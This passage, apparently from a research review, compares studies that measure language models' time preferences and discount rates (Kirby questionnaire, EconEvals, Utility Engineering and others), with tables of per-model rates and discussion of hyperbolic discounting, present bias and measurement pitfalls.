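Another approach is to hold the dates fixed and change one amount until the preference switches. In the eight-row list in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), the later payment is always 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment, due in one week, starts at 20 cents and falls by one cent per row to 13. If a model takes 17 cents but turns down 16, its indifference point, S, is between the two. Both payments are delayed, so k solves S/(1 + 7k) = 20/(1 + 28k) and lies between 0.009 and 0.013.

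The first row is a useful check, because few choosers would prefer to receive the same 20 cents three weeks later. In the second row, waiting three weeks to receive 20 cents instead of 19 earns interest at 89 per cent a year, so choosers with annual discount rates of 5 and 80 per cent would answer every row the same way. A list can distinguish two rates only if the rate implied by one of its rows falls between them, and whole-cent steps are too coarse for a 20-cent payment.

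In studies of people, experimenters often adjust the amount after each answer. Madden, Petry and colleagues asked opioid-dependent participants and controls to choose between a hypothetical 1,000 dollars later and some amount immediately, and varied the immediate amount until participants were indifferent. They repeated this at seven delays from one week to 25 years. Dividing each indifference point by 1,000 gives the discount weight at that delay, so the procedure traces the shape of the discount function without assuming a formula. An experimenter could do the same with a model by starting at 500 dollars and halving the remaining range after each answer, which would reach an accuracy of about one dollar in ten questions. A stray early answer would send the search into the wrong half, so the experimenter would need to repeat each question several times.

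*CogBench* (2024), a collection of psychology experiments adapted for language models, also looks for the switch from later to sooner payments. It scores the position of the switch from 0 to 19, where 0 means the model always waits. The score can rank models by patience, but it is not a discount rate.

### Fitting a curve to repeated choices

A model can give different answers to the same question, because it usually samples its words at random from a set of likely ones. Logistic regression uses this variation. It estimates how the odds of one answer change with the features of the question, here the amounts and the delay. The version in CamCOPS's *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)*, part of a software package for clinical assessments, amounts to

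log-odds of taking today's money = b₁ × (1 − A/S) + b₂ × D

When the chooser is indifferent, the odds are even and the log-odds are zero, so A/S = 1 + (b₂/b₁) × D, and k is b₂/b₁. If b₁ is 5 and b₂ is 0.05, k is 0.01. Doubling both coefficients leaves k unchanged but makes the choices less random. Offered 50 dollars today or 60 in 30 days, a chooser with the original coefficients takes the 50 dollars 62 per cent of the time, while one with the doubled coefficients takes it 73 per cent of the time.

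The regression is not limited to ten values of k, but CamCOPS warns that inconsistent answers can produce a negative k, which would mean that delay makes a payment more attractive. The regression also can't identify a single k from perfectly consistent answers, because every value between the last item where the chooser refused to wait and the first where it agreed to wait fits equally well.

No sensible discount curve fits some models' answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used amounts similar to Kirby's and modelled the probability of waiting as a function of the delay and the premium, the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one. That probability should rise with the premium and fall with the delay. For most of the models, including several that reason at length before answering, the fitted probability did not follow this pattern. Software could still calculate a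 k for these models, but it would predict their choices poorly.

### The EconEvals design

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by reporting two further scores alongside the rate. Its patience test is a set of separate questions, each with a prompt telling the model that it is "making a choice for a user" between 100 dollars right now and a larger amount later. The model has to explain its reasoning and pick one option.

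The later payment ranges from $100.10 to $105 in 10-cent steps for a one-month delay, from $100.50 to $115 in 50-cent steps for six months, from $101 to $120 in one-dollar steps for one year, and from $111 to $250 in one-dollar steps for five years. Fish and colleagues ask each question 20 times and swap the order of the options in half of the repetitions. The 240 offers therefore produce 4,800 choices per model.

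The first score is the annual interest rate that best fits these choices. A user with a continuously compounded rate r would be indifferent between 100 dollars now and 100 × exp(rT) dollars after T years. A model that applied that rate perfectly would always wait for more than this amount and never for less, so a graph of how often it waits against the amount offered would be a step from 0 to 1. The test compares the model's actual graph with the step for every rate from 0 to 20 per cent, at intervals of 0.1 percentage points. It measures the area between the two graphs as a share of the largest possible area, averages this share over the four delays, and selects the rate with the smallest average.

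Suppose a model facing a one-year delay never waits for 104 dollars or less, waits half the time for 105, and always waits for 106 or more. A step at 105 dollars corresponds to a rate of 4.9 per cent and leaves an area of 0.5 between the graphs. The offers span 19 dollars, so the distance is 0.5/19, or 0.03. At a rate of 10 per cent, the step would be at about 110.5 dollars and the distance would be 0.29.

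The reliability score is 1 minus the smallest distance, and it is 0.97 for this model at this delay. It shows how closely the choices follow any single rate. A model that always picked the first option, whatever it was, would wait in exactly 10 of the 20 repetitions of every question. All the candidate rates would then fit equally badly, with a reliability of 0.5. When rates tie, Fish and colleagues take the median, so the test would give an interest rate of 10 per cent even though the model's choices did not depend on the amounts of money.

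For the competency score, the prompt also includes an annual discount rate, between 1 and 20 per cent, that the user wants decisions to follow. The test then offers the two amounts just below the point of indifference and the two just above it. At a rate of 5 per cent and a delay of one year, that point is $105.13, so the model should refuse to wait for $104 or $105 but agree to wait for $106 or $107. The score is the proportion of correct answers.

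A model with high reliability but low competency may make the same mistake every time. If it tried to apply a rate of 5 per cent but left out compounding, it would accept 125 dollars in five years instead of requiring 128, and the test would measure its rate as about 4.5 per cent. A model with high competency but low reliability can apply any rate it is told to use but has no settled rate of its own. Nearly all the models that Fish and colleagues tested scored at least 0.8 for reliability and 0.9 for competency, so their measured rates describe their choices on this test.

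A model's reliability score can fall because its answers are random or because it uses a different discount rate for each delay. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored at least 0.89 at each delay but only 0.84 overall, partly because it was much less patient over one month than over longer periods. A perfect hyperbolic discounter would lose points for the same reason. Reliability at each delay is therefore a better measure of noise, while comparing the rates across delays better shows the shape of the discount function.

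The two instruments also cover different ranges. The EconEvals rates, roughly 4 to 11 per cent a year, all fall below the second row of the Kirby table, and the questionnaire barely distinguishes between respondents at rates that low.

### Threats to the measurement

The Kirby questionnaire has been public since 1999, so a model may have learned its items, scoring rule and typical human results during training. Ozer and Nti multiplied the amounts by 1.3 in half of their runs. This leaves k unchanged because the amounts enter the formula only as a ratio. For example, $54 and $55 become $70.20 and $71.50. Rounding these to $70 and $72 would raise the item's k by half, to 0.00024, so the new amounts must include cents. New amounts prevent a model from repeating memorised answers, though it may still recognise the format and answer as it thinks a patient person should.

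Models may also favour an option because of its position or letter. Ozer and Nti, like Fish and colleagues, swap the order of the options, which prevents this bias from being mistaken for patience or impatience on average. Ozer and Nti also randomise the order of the 27 items each time. The original questionnaire has a fixed order, which, according to *Utility of Machine-Learning Approaches to Identify Behavioral Markers for Substance Use Disorders*, is arranged so that an item's position does not correlate with its amounts, delay or k.

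Swapping the order of the options between runs can miss a model that gives the same letter to every question. Ozer and Nti made today's payment option A throughout half of the runs and option B throughout the other half. A model that always answered A would get a k of 0.25 in the first half and 0.00016 in the second, with 100 per cent consistency in both. They therefore repeated an analysis without the same-letter runs. Removing 44 of 630 runs reduced an apparent 40 per cent rise in k, after a prompt about failure and criticism, to a statistically insignificant 11 per cent. However, this exclusion can also remove truly patient models, which give the same letter throughout when the later payment is always option B. Changing the order from item to item avoids the need for it, since a model that ignored the content would then look as inconsistent as one answering at random.

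Asking all the questions together can make a model look more consistent than it is. Ozer and Nti's models answered the 27 items in a single conversation, where earlier answers can influence later ones. EconEvals presented each choice separately, so a clean switch from one option to the other is stronger evidence of a stable rule. Repeated runs in either study are not like a sample of different people, because thirty runs of one model measure only how much that model's answers vary.

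The money offered to a model is usually hypothetical. In experiments with people, researchers can pay out on one of the choices, as *The Resting-State Neural Network of Delay Discounting* did for every participant, or rely on evidence that payment makes little difference. *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors* cites research in which people discounted real and hypothetical rewards at similar rates. This supports using hypothetical rewards with people, who know what it is like to wait for money and spend it, but it does not carry over to a model, which has done neither.

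Paying the model would not solve this, because it has no expenses to meet and will not experience the 117 days. The Qwen model that always waited explained that an "AI has no immediate financial need or subjective time preference". The best available control is to have the model choose for someone who can spend the money, as in EconEvals. This makes the question meaningful but changes what the answer measures. A model that waits for anything above 5 per cent may be giving sound financial advice, because a user who can save and borrow should discount at the market rate. In one of 20 repetitions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took 100 dollars now over 105 in a month. It reasoned that the payer might default, that the user might forget to claim the money, and that 5 dollars was not worth the trouble. None of these reasons is a pure time preference. A prompt could rule out the first two by stating that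 both payments are guaranteed and automatic.

### Separating steep discounting from present bias

*Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) points out that the smaller payment in the Kirby questionnaire always comes today. The 100 dollars in EconEvals also comes today. A model that takes today's money may therefore discount steeply or have present bias. To find out which, a test has to offer the same two amounts, separated by the same length of time, with and without an added delay before the first payment.

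The table applies this to one of the Kirby items, a choice between $54 today and $80 in 30 days. All three choosers take the $54, and each values the delayed $80 at about $50 or $51.

| Chooser | 54 today or 80 in 30 days | 54 tomorrow or 80 in 31 days | 54 in 30 days or 80 in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.985 per day | Takes the 54 | Takes the 54 | Takes the 54 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.65, δ = 0.999 per day | Takes the 54 | Waits | Waits |
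| Hyperbolic, k = 0.02 per day | Takes the 54 | Takes the 54 | Waits |

The quasi-hyperbolic chooser changes its choice after one added day, whereas the hyperbolic chooser starts to wait only when the added delay reaches 13 days. An experimenter who used only the first and last columns would detect that preferences change with distance, but would also need a short added delay to tell these two choosers apart.

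Researchers already use parts of this design. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of environmental disadvantage* describes a study of young people in which the smaller payment came either immediately or after two weeks, and the larger one came later. *CogBench* includes a choice between $500 in 12 months and $600 in 24 months. The matching immediate choice would be $500 now or $600 in 12 months. The list of 20-cent payments could be the delayed half of a test if the experimenter also offered the same amounts today and in three weeks.

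A change of choice after an added delay can have causes other than present bias. If the user has to remember to collect any future payment, that inconvenience makes only the larger payment less attractive when the smaller one is immediate, but it makes both less attractive when both are delayed. A fixed inconvenience of this kind would produce much the same pattern as β. Fish and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the higher interest rates they often found at one month. Guaranteeing automatic payment is therefore especially important in this test.

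Halevy's experiment showed that people whose answers reverse between two questions asked on the same day will not necessarily change their minds when the date arrives. By contrast, if a model isn't retrained and each conversation starts afresh, a question about "today" and "in 30 days" is the same whenever someone asks it, so the model's answers should follow the same pattern next month. A reversal in the added-delay test would then predict a real change of plan. The prediction is less reliable for an agent that can read its own earlier notes, because a record of the original plan may affect the later choice.

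## How patient language models are

Estimates of language models' annual discount rates range from under 4 per cent to more than 200 per cent. Some of the highest come from older models, but the choice of test affects the estimate at least as much as the model's age. Researchers often summarise their results by comparing a model with people, but estimates for people vary even more widely.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

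In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer as survey participants who earn tokens. Each question offered 1,000 tokens in one month or a larger number between one and 36 months after that. Waiting earned annual interest of 5 to 200 per cent, so the payment after an extra three years ranged from 1,157 to 27,000 tokens. Goli and Singh put the smaller payment a month away to keep present bias out of the choices. The models sometimes replied that an AI has no preferences, so the researchers began every conversation with a line in which the model agrees to take part.

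GPT-3.5 took the later reward 22 per cent of the time, regardless of its size. The amounts influenced its choices only when both rewards were due at the same time. Its choices have no discount rate, so the 22 per cent can't be converted into one.

GPT-4 chose the later reward more often as the interest rose. Goli and Singh estimated its discount rate at roughly 170 to 220 per cent a year, and at 119 per cent when they asked in English about dollars instead of tokens. The human experiments they use for comparison found rates of 4 to 30 per cent with dollars, and 25 and 28 per cent with Danish kroner. When Goli and Singh told GPT-4 to reason step by step before choosing, it took the later reward 34.5 per cent of the time instead of 16 per cent, and its estimated discount rate fell to between 120 and 150 per cent.

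GPT-4's patience also varied with the language of the question. Across 22 languages, it chose the later reward least often in Russian (4.9 per cent of the time) and most often in Malay (29 per cent). Earlier research had found that people save and plan more if their language lets them describe the future in the present tense, as German and Mandarin do. GPT-4 was slightly more patient in such languages, with an estimated discount rate of 172 to 195 per cent, against 195 to 221 per cent in the others. This difference is much smaller than the one between Russian and Malay, and the languages ranked differently for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a general effect of grammar explains little of the variation.

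Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, also found models less patient than people. They asked models to choose between 1,000 dollars after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller sum immediately. They repeated each question 100 times and fitted a hyperbola to the indifference points. Before this, they tested whether each model valued money less the later it came and preferred some money to none. Only three of the nine models passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the finding covers only those three. Over delays this long, even an ordinary interest rate implies a large discount. At 5 per cent a year, 1,000 dollars in 50 years is worth 87 dollars today.

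On a different set of questions, GPT-4 gave more patient answers than people did. Thaler asked people how much they would need in three months in place of 15 dollars today, and their median discount rate was 277 per cent a year, continuously compounded. GPT-4's was 115 per cent, which corresponds to asking for 20 dollars.

This hardly contradicts the earlier findings about GPT-4 itself. Someone who wants a third more for every three months' wait wants 216 per cent more after a year, which is within the range that Goli and Singh estimated. GPT-4 was about equally impatient in the two experiments, but the people it was compared with differed. It looked impatient next to participants with rates of 30 per cent or less, and patient next to Thaler's participants, who wanted twice as much after three months, or 16 times as much after a year at the same rate. In a third comparison, *The emergence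 of economic rationality of GPT* (Chen and Liu, 2025) studied how GPT divides a budget, including between earlier and later dates, and found preferences only slightly different from people's.

### Choosing for a user

Fourteen of the 16 models that Fish and colleagues tested had discount rates between 3.8 and 7.5 per cent a year, close to the interest rates a saver or borrower might get at a bank. In this test, EconEvals, a model chooses for a user between 100 dollars now and a larger amount later. The models came out between May 2024 and November 2025, and the table groups them by developer, in order of release.

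| Model | Annual discount rate, per cent | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9 | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5 | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5 | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8 | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3 | 0.84 |
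| GPT-4o | 6.7 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | 3.9 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9 | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9 | 0.88 |

Newer models more reliably applied one interest rate throughout, and release date accounts for about half of the variation in reliability between models. The rates themselves have no steady trend. Anthropic's fell by half between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, while Google's newest model in the test had more than twice the rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

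The high reliability in EconEvals may not hold in other formats. In *Sparks of Rationality*, most models' choices fitted no sensible discount curve. That experiment offered later payments of about 25, 55 and 85 dollars, with a neutral instruction to pick one option. EconEvals names a user and asks for an explanation, which may prompt a model to calculate the return on waiting as a financial adviser would.

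### Scores on the Kirby questionnaire

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (June 2026) compares models with people on the Kirby questionnaire, where a lower discount rate (k) means more patience. Claude, Gemini and the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 all had a k of 0.0016 per day, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had a k of 0.0025. The human benchmark is 0.013, five to eight times as high.

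Reasoning step by step made the smaller of the two Qwen models less patient and the larger one more patient. The paper describes the smaller model's change as stronger present bias, though the questionnaire can't distinguish that from steeper discounting at every delay. GPT-4 also became more patient when it reasoned, but the smaller Qwen model's result means that reasoning can't be assumed to increase patience.

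The newest scores are from September 2026, when Ozer and Nti tested seven models and found median k values from 0.0003 to 0.006. The least patient model discounted 20 times as steeply as the most patient.

### Putting the tests on one scale

If k is measured per day, a chooser wants a payment delayed by D days to be 1 + kD times as large as an immediate one. With k = 0.0016 and a delay of 365 days, that is 1.58, so the chooser wants 58 per cent more. Because the discounting is hyperbolic, the equivalent annual rate falls as the delay grows. A k of 0.0016 corresponds to a continuously compounded rate of 57 per cent a year over one month, 46 per cent over one year and 27 per cent over five. Any comparison with an ordinary interest rate therefore has to specify the delay.

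The next table uses a delay of one year. The two rows for Thaler's question assume that the three-month rate continues for the rest of the year.

| Chooser and test | Reported rate | Wanted in a year instead of 100 now |
|---|---|---|
| 16 models, Fish and colleagues | 3.8 to 11.4 per cent | 104 to 112 |
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 8B, Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.0016 | 158 |
| Qwen3 4B, Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.0025 | 191 |
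| Seven models, Ozer and Nti | k = 0.0003 to 0.006 | 111 to 319 |
| GPT-4, Goli and Singh, dollars | 119 per cent | 219 |
| GPT-4, Goli and Singh, tokens | 172 to 221 per cent | 272 to 321 |
| GPT-4, Thaler's question | 115 per cent | 316 |
| People, Danish experiments | 25 to 28 per cent | 125 to 128 |
| People, Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.013 | 575 |
| People, Thaler's question | 277 per cent | 1,600 |

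Claude and Gemini are much more patient than people on the Kirby questionnaire, but they would still want 58 per cent more to wait a year. That is about ten times the typical rate in EconEvals and about twice what the Danish participants wanted. A model described as more patient than people may therefore still discount at far above a market rate.

The gap also shows in individual choices. A model with a k of 0.0016 generally takes 22 dollars today over 25 in 136 days, turning down interest of 34 per cent a year. A chooser who applied 11.4 per cent, the highest rate in EconEvals, would wait for the 25 dollars. Such a chooser would take the earlier payment only on the three least generous items, and would have a k of 0.00025.

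A chooser with a k of 0.0016 would take the immediate $100 in 238 of the 240 EconEvals offers and would wait only for $104.90 or $105 in one month. The EconEvals scoring rule would then give the chooser an overall rate of 20 per cent, because that is the highest rate the rule considers.

### Why the tests disagree

The Kirby scale is coarse, but that explains little of the gap. A score of 0.0016 covers every k from 0.0010 to 0.0025, so the choices of a model with that score could imply a premium of 37 to 91 per cent for waiting a year. Even 37 per cent is three times the highest EconEvals figure. The coarseness matters more when comparing models within the questionnaire, where the two Qwen models are less than one full step apart.

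The sums in the questionnaire are smaller, and *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* found that models, like people, discount small sums more steeply. It also found that the embeddings of large amounts of money (the lists of numbers that encode their meaning in a model) were closer to those of words about delay and the future. This association between words could make a model seem more patient about large sums, even if it never weighed the trouble of waiting against the reward.

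But some of the Kirby payments are as large as 85 dollars, not far from the 100 dollars in EconEvals. A more obvious difference is that some Kirby items offer very little for waiting, such as one extra dollar after 117 days. Yet Fish and colleagues estimated GPT-5's rate for a one-month delay at 5.4 per cent, which means it would wait a month for about 45 cents. A small gain evidently does not make every model refuse to wait.

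The questionnaire also uses shorter delays, from one week to about six months, whereas those in EconEvals extend to five years. Models often discount more steeply over short delays, but not steeply enough to explain the difference in rates. Over one month, the EconEvals rates ranged from 3.1 to 24.8 per cent, whereas a k of 0.0016 corresponds to 57 per cent. Over six months, the EconEvals rates ranged from 3.8 to 12.4 per cent, and the same k corresponds to 51 per cent.

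The most likely explanation is that the model plays different roles. In EconEvals, it chooses for a user, who could put the money in a savings account. The Kirby items are about what "you" would prefer, and Goli and Singh explicitly told GPT-4 to answer as a survey participant. When prompted in these last two ways, a model may imitate the impatience of human participants instead of applying its own discount rate.

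In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, one model explained its answers after working through the list of choices about 20 cents. It wrote that someone with no time preference would always wait, but that humans are impatient, so it had estimated a discount rate "commonly observed in such experiments". This shows that the model could identify the experiment and its usual result, though an explanation written afterwards may not describe how the model produced its answers.

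Ross and colleagues found a related difference in choices about gambles, where GPT-4's attitude to losses depended on whether it played a person of a certain age or advised one. It became less averse to losses when it played a teenager, but when it gave advice, it encouraged senior citizens to worry less about losses. If the same is true of choices about time, a model's discount rate as a participant would poorly predict the advice it gives.

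The evidence for this explanation is still indirect, because EconEvals and the Kirby studies differ in more than the model's role. They tested different versions of the models, and models in EconEvals also had to explain each choice. Ozer and Nti's most patient model wasn't choosing for a user, yet its k was 0.0003, which is 11 per cent after a year and just within the EconEvals range. The questionnaire therefore doesn't always produce high rates. Giving one model the same 27 items twice, once for itself and once for a user with a savings account, would measure the effect of the role directly.

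These rates probably include more than pure time preference, whatever the role. Goli and Singh sorted the topics in GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and found that, as the gap between the two payments grew, risk and uncertainty took up a larger share, alternative investments a smaller one, and urgent needs about the same. If the explanations reflect the reasons for the choices, part of GPT-4's high rate was an allowance for the chance that the tokens would never arrive.

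Models choosing for a user can also give extreme or inconsistent answers when waiting takes up the user's own time. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models would have a user accept between $1 and $25 for a one-hour delay to an appointment. The study varied only the user's country, across 193 countries, and repeated the test with three wordings. For European users, the average amount at which a model started to accept ranged from $6.30 for GLM-5.2 to $20.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All five models accepted less for African users than for European users, and GLM-5.2 accepted about a sixth as much.

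These sums are mainly a price for a lost hour, so they are closer to an opportunity cost than to a discount rate. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, average income accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation between countries, while people's patience, as measured in human studies, accounted for less than 30 per cent.

For some models, the sums also depended heavily on the wording. With two of the wordings, Mistral Large 3's answers averaged between 9 and 18 dollars, depending on the continent, but with the third it answered 25 dollars for every country. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had applied a rate of about 5.5 per cent fairly consistently in EconEvals, also answered 25 dollars for most countries with the third wording.

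## Whether models discount hyperbolically or show present bias

Two models with the same average discount rate can behave differently as a payoff approaches, because one whose rate falls with delay may abandon its plan. Researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" loosely for falling discount rates, preference reversals and present bias, but each needs its own evidence. The k values from the Kirby questionnaire are not evidence for any of them, because the scoring method assumes a hyperbola and estimates the k that fits best.

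### A hyperbolic curve for GPT-4o

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether language models have coherent preferences, provides the main evidence for a hyperbolic curve. In each question of its discounting experiment, the model replied with a single letter to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the choices to find the multiple of $1,000 at which the model would be indifferent. The discount weight at that delay is 1 divided by this multiple.

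They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to each model's weights. The hyperbola closely matched the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the exponential did not. The hyperbola was more accurate, and the exponential less accurate, for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that researchers use as a rough measure of capability.

The more capable models' greater consistency can't fully explain this trend, since less noise should improve the fit of both curves. But Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose choices produced no consistent discount curve, so the trend describes only the remaining models. The same filter might have removed most of the models in *Sparks of Rationality*, where Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B often followed the expected pattern less well than the Llama models.

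The range of offers may also have favoured a hyperbolic fit. An exponential discounter with a rate above 68 per cent a year would turn down even 30,000 dollars in five years, so the experiment could not find its indifference point at that delay. Goli and Singh's estimates for GPT-4 were all well above 68 per cent. A steep exponential discounter might therefore have been excluded as inconsistent, or have produced a curve that levelled off only because the offers went no higher.

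### What the better fit shows

Every question in this experiment offered 1,000 dollars now, so the models never chose between two future payments and the experiment could not observe a preference reversal. A hyperbolic curve predicts reversals only if a model compares two future payments by discounting each back to today. People don't always do this. In Daniel Read's experiment, they discounted less over a two-year period as a whole than over the same period divided into parts. Measured from today, such people's discount rate falls as the delay grows, even if they treat all intervals of the same length alike.

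A falling rate can also come from doubts about payment. Sozou showed that someone with no pure time preference who is unsure how risky it is to wait can discount along an exact hyperbola. A hyperbola can also fit better than an exponential when the discount rate is constant. Suppose a model discounts at 1 per cent a month and also takes 30 per cent off any promised payment, however long the delay, for the chance that it falls through. Its weights are 0.69 at one month, 0.62 at 12 months and 0.38 at 60. Neither curve describes these weights correctly, but over delays of 1, 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 months, the best exponential misses them by 0.11 on average and the best hyperbola by 0.08.

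GPT-4o is probably not such a case, because a one-off drop that large would leave an obvious gap between the hyperbola and the data at one month. But the comparison included only two candidates, and the better one may still be wrong.

Mazeika and colleagues also infer from the hyperbolic shape that larger models "place considerable weight on future value". But that weight depends on how steep the hyperbola is. Claude and Gemini had a k of 0.0016 per day on the Kirby questionnaire, which gives a payoff in five years a weight of 0.26. An exponential discounter with a rate of 5 per cent a year would give the same payoff a weight of 0.78, and would give more weight than the hyperbolic discounter to any payoff less than about 76 years away.

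The inference is correct if the hyperbolic and exponential curves agree at an earlier date. An exponential discounter who matches the same hyperbola at one year would give the five-year payoff a weight of only 0.10. The hyperbolic discounter cares more about the distant future than that exponential discounter does, but it may still care little.

If anything, the GPT-4o result suggests steep discounting. At 6 per cent a year, exponential and hyperbolic discount curves that match at five years differ by at most about 0.01 before then. One curve could hardly fit well and the other badly unless the model discounted much more steeply than that.

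### Rates at different delays

GPT-4o did discount at about 6 per cent in EconEvals when it chose for a user over periods of six months or more. The two experiments therefore seem to have measured different behaviour in versions of the same model. In EconEvals, the model had to choose for someone else and explain why, whereas in the other experiment it had to say which outcome it preferred and could reply only with a letter.

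EconEvals allows a simple check on the shape of the curve, because Fish and colleagues estimated a separate annual rate for each delay.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.1 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 8.4 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
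| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.4 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| o4-mini | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
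| Grok 3 Beta | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

A hyperbolic discounter's discount rate would fall with each longer delay, and only Gemini 3 Pro Preview's did. Nine of the 16 models had their highest rate at one month. However, 12 of the 16, including every Claude model, had a higher rate at five years than at one year, the opposite of what hyperbolic discounting predicts. Some of these differences are small, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's choices at five years were too erratic for its rate there to be reliable.

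Even where the discount rate drops sharply after the first month, the drop is too large to fit a hyperbola. The rates of GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro Preview both halve between one month and six months. A hyperbola would fall that fast only if its one-month rate were about 700 per cent a year.

Fish and colleagues suggest that models may be allowing for a switching cost, meaning some trouble or expense in taking the later payment. They mention hyperbolic discounting as an alternative, citing Mazeika and colleagues. The next table compares the two explanations. Each hyperbolic curve matches the model's one-month rate. Under the switching-cost explanation, a model requires a flat sum for any wait (56 cents for GPT-4o and $1.33 for Gemini) and otherwise discounts at a constant 6 or 9 per cent a year.

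| Delay | GPT-4o, measured | Hyperbola | 56 cents and 6 per cent | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, measured | Hyperbola | $1.33 and 9 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| 6 months | 6.4 | 12.4 | 7.1 | 12.4 | 23.6 | 11.6 |
| 1 year | 5.7 | 12.0 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 22.4 | 10.3 |
| 5 years | 6.0 | 9.9 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 16.2 | 9.3 |

A fixed cost fits much better than a hyperbola. It has two adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has only one, but no value of k would make the hyperbola fall quickly at first and then level off at rates this low. Gemini's explanation in one repetition, that 5 dollars was not worth the trouble of a future payment, also suggests a fixed cost.

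Most of the newer models need neither explanation. GPT-5's rates stay between 4.7 and 5.4 per cent and those of Claude 4.5 Opus between 5.1 and 5.8, so both come close to exponential discounting. These results count against a general trend toward more hyperbolic discounting in more capable models. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* also found that models discount exponentially, unlike people.

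### Tests for reversals

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases. One test looked for preference reversals by offering the same choice at two distances in time, in the style of the economist Ariel Rubinstein. For each bias, they wrote a pair of question templates and had GPT-4o adapt them to 200 management decisions, such as those of a clinical operations manager at a drug company. Each decision had five versions, giving 1,000 pairs per bias. The models answered the two questions in each pair separately, so they could not compare their answers to make them agree.

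The score for each pair runs from −1 to 1, and a model that answers at random averages 0. On hyperbolic discounting, the 20 models averaged 0.24, the tenth-highest average of the 30 biases, and none had a negative score. The highest scores were 0.80 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and 0.42 for Qwen2.5 72B. GPT-4o scored 0.22 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.03.

These averages suggest that distance shifted most of the models' answers in the human direction, usually not by much, but they don't show what share of choices reversed. A model that moves from 4 to 3 on the battery's seven-point answer scale scores 0.25, although it has only gone from indifference to a slight preference. A few complete reversals among many unchanged answers could produce the same average.

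Larger models were not consistently more hyperbolic in these results. The bias was stronger in the larger version of GPT-4o and of Llama 3.1, where it rose from 0.11 at 8 billion parameters to 0.38 at 405 billion. It was weaker in the larger versions of Gemma 2 (0.18, against 0.35 for the smaller) and WizardLM-2 (0.02, against 0.26). All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and several of the newer models in EconEvals applied a nearly constant discount rate.

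Other studies contain parts of a reversal test. *CogBench* adds four questions about anomalies in discounting to its choices about gains and losses, but it runs the whole set only once per model, so a single stray answer could look like a reversal. Goli and Singh asked questions in which both payments were delayed, but had no matching questions with an immediate payment for comparison.

Models' explanations of their choices are weak evidence of how they discount. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, a model that worked through the list of 20-cent payments switched to the later payment when the earlier one fell to 16 cents. Its explanation was that this reflected a common pattern in which people balance time and value, "often exhibiting hyperbolic discounting". But its choices did not demonstrate hyperbolic discounting, because the dates in that list never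 changed and an exponential discounter would also switch once the earlier payment became small enough.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models, 100 times each, and sorted the answers into rational ones, irrational ones typical of people, and the rest. Six of the questions concerned preferences about risk and time, and ten concerned beliefs, such as probability judgments.

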